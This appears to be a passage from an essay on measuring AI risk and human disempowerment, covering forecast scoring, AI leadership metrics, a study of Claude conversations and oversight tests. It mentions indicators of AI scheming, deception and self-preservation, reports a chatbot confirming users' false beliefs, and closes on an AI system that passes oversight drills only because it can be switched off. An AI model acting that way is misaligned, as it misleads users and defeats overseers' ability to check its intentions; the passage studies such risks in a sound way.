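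*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He could see that risk and still expect most people to survive. Ranking these people from most to least worried would be a mistake, because they each estimated something different.

### The scoring problem

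Forecasters normally learn from their mistakes because events prove them right or wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it stays dry and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains. Lower scores are better, and over many days forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

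Scoring forecasts no longer rewards honesty when the event would kill everyone who could record the result. Suppose the real chance of extinction is 30%, and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. If someone could record every result, a forecaster who said 30% would expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who said 0% would expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. But only survivors can record results, so the only scores ever recorded will be 0.09 for the honest forecaster and a perfect 0 for the one who said 0%.

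Survival is also weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and we think each equally likely to be right. The first expert therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%. If humanity survives the ten years, our confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%.

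Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers it a serious failing that the warnings can't be tested. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them", she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Her standard would rule out any probability for a single event, including an engineer's estimate of the chance that a particular reactor will melt down. But engineers can test the reactor's pumps and valves separately. People who predict extinction from AI should also give their critics something to check, such as a list of steps that would have to come first.

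Disempowerment would leave people alive to judge the forecasts, but they might have to wait centuries. A judge in 2100 could establish that people had lost their influence, but not that they would never regain it. FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* has the same difficulty, because its definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a collapse in which the human population stays below a million for at least a million years.

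FRI tried two ways around the problem. In the 2022 tournament it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other skilled forecasters will say and FRI rewards them for getting close. The scores are available within months. The method works if skilled forecasters tend to be accurate, but if they share a blind spot, the method rewards participants for having it too.

FRI's other approach was to ask about events that would come sooner, and by 2025 it could check some of the answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July. This is evidence that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but it is not clear that their estimates of extinction risk were also too low, because predicting how good AI will be at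 mathematics is different from predicting whether it will harm people. FRI also found little relationship between how accurate participants had been on short-range questions and how much long-run risk they saw.

### Measuring who leads in AI

Measurements of leadership in AI depend on what analysts count, though leadership still looks much easier to measure than doom because there are papers, chips and sales to count. In a 2020 brief for CSET, Murdick, Dunham and Melot showed this with a simple model of national competition in AI research. They varied the datasets and the method for deciding which papers were about AI, and the picture of the competition changed.

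An invented example shows how accurate counts can produce different leaders. Country A publishes 100 papers on computer vision and 50 on language, while country B publishes 70 and 110. If AI research means only computer vision, A leads by 100 to 70. If it also includes language, B leads by 180 to 150. Then someone adds a second database with 60 of A's papers from journals the first one missed, and A leads again by 210 to 180.

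To identify AI research papers, Murdick and colleagues trained a machine-learning system on the judgements of a large group of AI experts. It did significantly better than other methods at finding the papers those experts would call AI research. Using it, they found that China led in computer vision and the United States in language processing, while China had made significant progress in robotics. The rankings are now old, but a single national ranking would still conceal such differences between fields. Even a better definition of AI research can't settle whether vision matters more than language.

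Sriram Krishnan's measure, the share of the world's AI tokens that run on American technology, has similar problems. Suppose two models answer a question equally well, one in 500 tokens and the other in 5,000 because it reasons at greater length. The second model would appear to have ten times the market. Surveys of cloud companies would also miss anyone who downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on a laptop.

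It is also unclear which country should get credit for a token. A student in Jakarta might use an Indonesian app built on a Chinese model that runs on American chips. An analyst could count the token for China, for America, or partly for each. Counting revenue avoids some of this confusion, but then every free model has a market share of zero, however many people depend on it.

### Indicators of disempowerment

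There is no agreed measure of how much power people have lost to AI. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that people could gradually lose their influence, propose separate measures for the economy, culture and government. Statisticians could report AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could estimate how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how much AI contributes to drafting laws and deciding legal cases.

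These measures track dependence, but an institution can depend on AI without being powerless. A parliament that uses AI to draft every bill may be stronger if its members understand the bills and can reject them. Sienicki and Sienicki's account of human agency suggests also measuring whether people can still shape important objectives, challenge decisions, and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A government agency that replaced its AI supplier after public complaints would do well on this test, even if AI handled most of its work.

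Stix and colleagues suggest looking at what AI systems are in a position to do. They use "state of vulnerability" for a condition in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. An inspector could list where each system works, which tools it can use, and what it may do without approval. The list would give governments a warning before any harm occurred. But society could remain vulnerable for decades without a disaster, so evidence of vulnerability would show only that one was possible.

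A third approach is to watch how AI systems behave. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for seven indicators, including scheming, deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. These could reveal a system that was trying to escape control, but they would not detect disempowerment in which every system obeys its owner while employers and governments stop needing anyone else.

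Any of these measures could also fail to show who was losing. If AI tripled the influence of a thousand executives and removed everyone else's, a measure of human influence over AI might show no change. Some indicators, such as wages, might show no sign of trouble until very late.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest study of disempowerment in real use so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., January 2026), looks at individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

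The classifier looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less able to direct their own life. Claude might confirm a false belief, for instance by agreeing with a user who thinks that neighbours are persecuting them. It might make a value judgement for the user, such as declaring their partner toxic. Or it might decide what the user does, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

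| Severe potential for | How often |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 conversations |

These rates are low, but 1 in 1,300 is still more than 1,100 conversations in the sample. Milder forms were much more common. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, where people are most likely to ask what they should feel or do. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the potential for disempowerment increased over time. The researchers could not say why. The models had changed, but the people using them and the kinds of conversation they chose to rate may have changed too.

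Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with a greater potential for disempowerment. A company that relied on user approval to judge whether its product was good for people could therefore be badly misled. However, when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, their ratings were lower than usual, and some expressed regret. Those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly, presumably because they still held the beliefs.

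The study measured only the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what a person did after closing the chat, or how they would have behaved without it. The classifier could also misjudge cases, such as when someone asks for a finished message to a landlord just because they are busy. The results cover one company's consumer product, so they may not apply to other chatbots or to AI at work.

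The quality of individual conversations is also a weak measure of whether a civilisation will be lost, because governments could stop needing their citizens even if every chatbot gave excellent personal advice. The study is better evidence about culture, where people's influence depends on forming their own opinions. If millions of people let AI decide what they value, elections might still reflect their views, but those views might not be entirely their own.

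### Goodhart's law

An indicator may track an outcome well until someone tries to improve the indicator's value. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose an official in a benefits office reviews 48 AI decisions a day, spends ten minutes on each, and often finds mistakes. The government takes this as a sign that people are in control, and orders every office to have a human approve every AI decision. As claims increase, the office gives her 960 decisions a day, which leaves 30 seconds for each. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and the share of decisions with human approval is still 100%, but she now approves almost everything without reading it.

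The government could instead plant some flawed decisions and count how many she catches. This would measure control much better, because she can do well only if she has the time and knowledge to judge the decisions. But it would also become less reliable if her office trained staff to recognise the planted cases. Inspectors could keep changing the flaws, though they would need enough skill to invent errors that the AI system might really make. If AI decisions became too complicated for any human to check, inspectors would need another AI to write the test.

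### Cluelessness about distant consequences

Even with perfect indicators, we might not be able to tell which actions today make the distant future better. The philosopher James Lenman raised this doubt in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she becomes an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even a trivial act can affect who meets whom and which children are born, and those children have descendants, so nobody could foresee most of an act's consequences.

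A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so he could ignore both possibilities and consider only her life. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this for simple cases like the bandit's. She thinks the real problem arises when we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them. For example, saving a child's life may change the size of the future population, and people can argue at length about whether that is good.

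It is often unclear whether an AI policy makes a good future more likely. Restricting chip exports may slow a dangerous rival, or it may push that rival to build its own chips and distrust everyone else. Suppose one analyst concludes from the evidence that a restriction could change the chance of a good future by anywhere from −2 to +3 percentage points. If she uses the midpoint, +0.5, she will favour the restriction. Another analyst may read the same evidence as supporting a range of −3 to +2, with a midpoint of −0.5, and oppose it. Neither can show that the other has made a mistake.

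Some philosophers answer that we have to act anyway, and that a best guess is better than none. This is right as practical advice, but it gives little reason to trust the guess. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have a stronger reply, which is to work on outcomes that last. Most effects of an action spread out and become impossible to trace, but if humanity dies out this century, it will still be extinct in a million years. Anyone who thinks the future is likely to be good can then be fairly confident that preventing extinction improves it. But they still have to know which policies make extinction less likely. And people who think the future may contain more suffering than happiness will not accept that preventing extinction improves it.

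Another response is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and judge actions by the rest. For example, a rule requiring companies to report when their AI systems break into other companies' networks has obvious benefits within a year or two, whatever its effects in the year 3000. This may be a sensible way to choose policies, but it means giving up on showing that they lead to a good long-run outcome.

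Cluelessness also limits what a proxy can show, because interpreting one requires knowing which direction of change is good. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with Davidson that the share of income people earn from work had fallen by half, yet disagree about whether that was bad. They would see a warning, while Davidson, who thinks handing control to aligned AI could be right, might see people enjoying their leisure.

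### The test case

In the years before 2050, people can measure a good deal about where their world is heading:

| Question about 2050 | What people can measure in the 2030s | What they still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Has America won? | Which company's model is best, and how widely people use it | Whether the lead will be of any use to Americans |
| Can people overrule the AI systems? | How often officials catch planted errors and reverse decisions | Whether more capable systems will accept being reversed |
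| Is the loss of power permanent? | Which systems can act without approval, and how long it takes to replace them | Whether anyone will ever regain control |
| Are the systems benevolent? | Which requests they refuse, and how they behave in tests | How they will behave when nobody can correct them |
| Do the systems have experiences? | How they are built and what they report | Whether they feel anything |
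| How good is this future? | Income, health and contentment | How much better it could have been |

Suppose human judges reverse 5% of AI rulings in 2032 and 0.05% in 2042. The AI judges may have improved, or the human judges may no longer understand the cases. Planting errors in some of the rulings they review could distinguish between these explanations. If the human judges catch 90% of the planted errors in 2032 and 20% in 2042, they have lost much of their ability to oversee the courts, however good the rulings are.

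Governments could also hold drills. For example, human staff might take over one region's courts from the AI systems for a month each year. If the staff can reopen the courts within two days in 2035 but need five weeks in 2045, people are losing the means to govern themselves. The drills would let them discover this while they still have the authority to retrain judges or restrict the systems.

The drills would reveal much less about the systems' intentions. An AI system that hands back the courts in 2045 may respect human decisions, or it may comply because people can still switch it off. Both kinds of system would pass every drill as long as people could switch them off.
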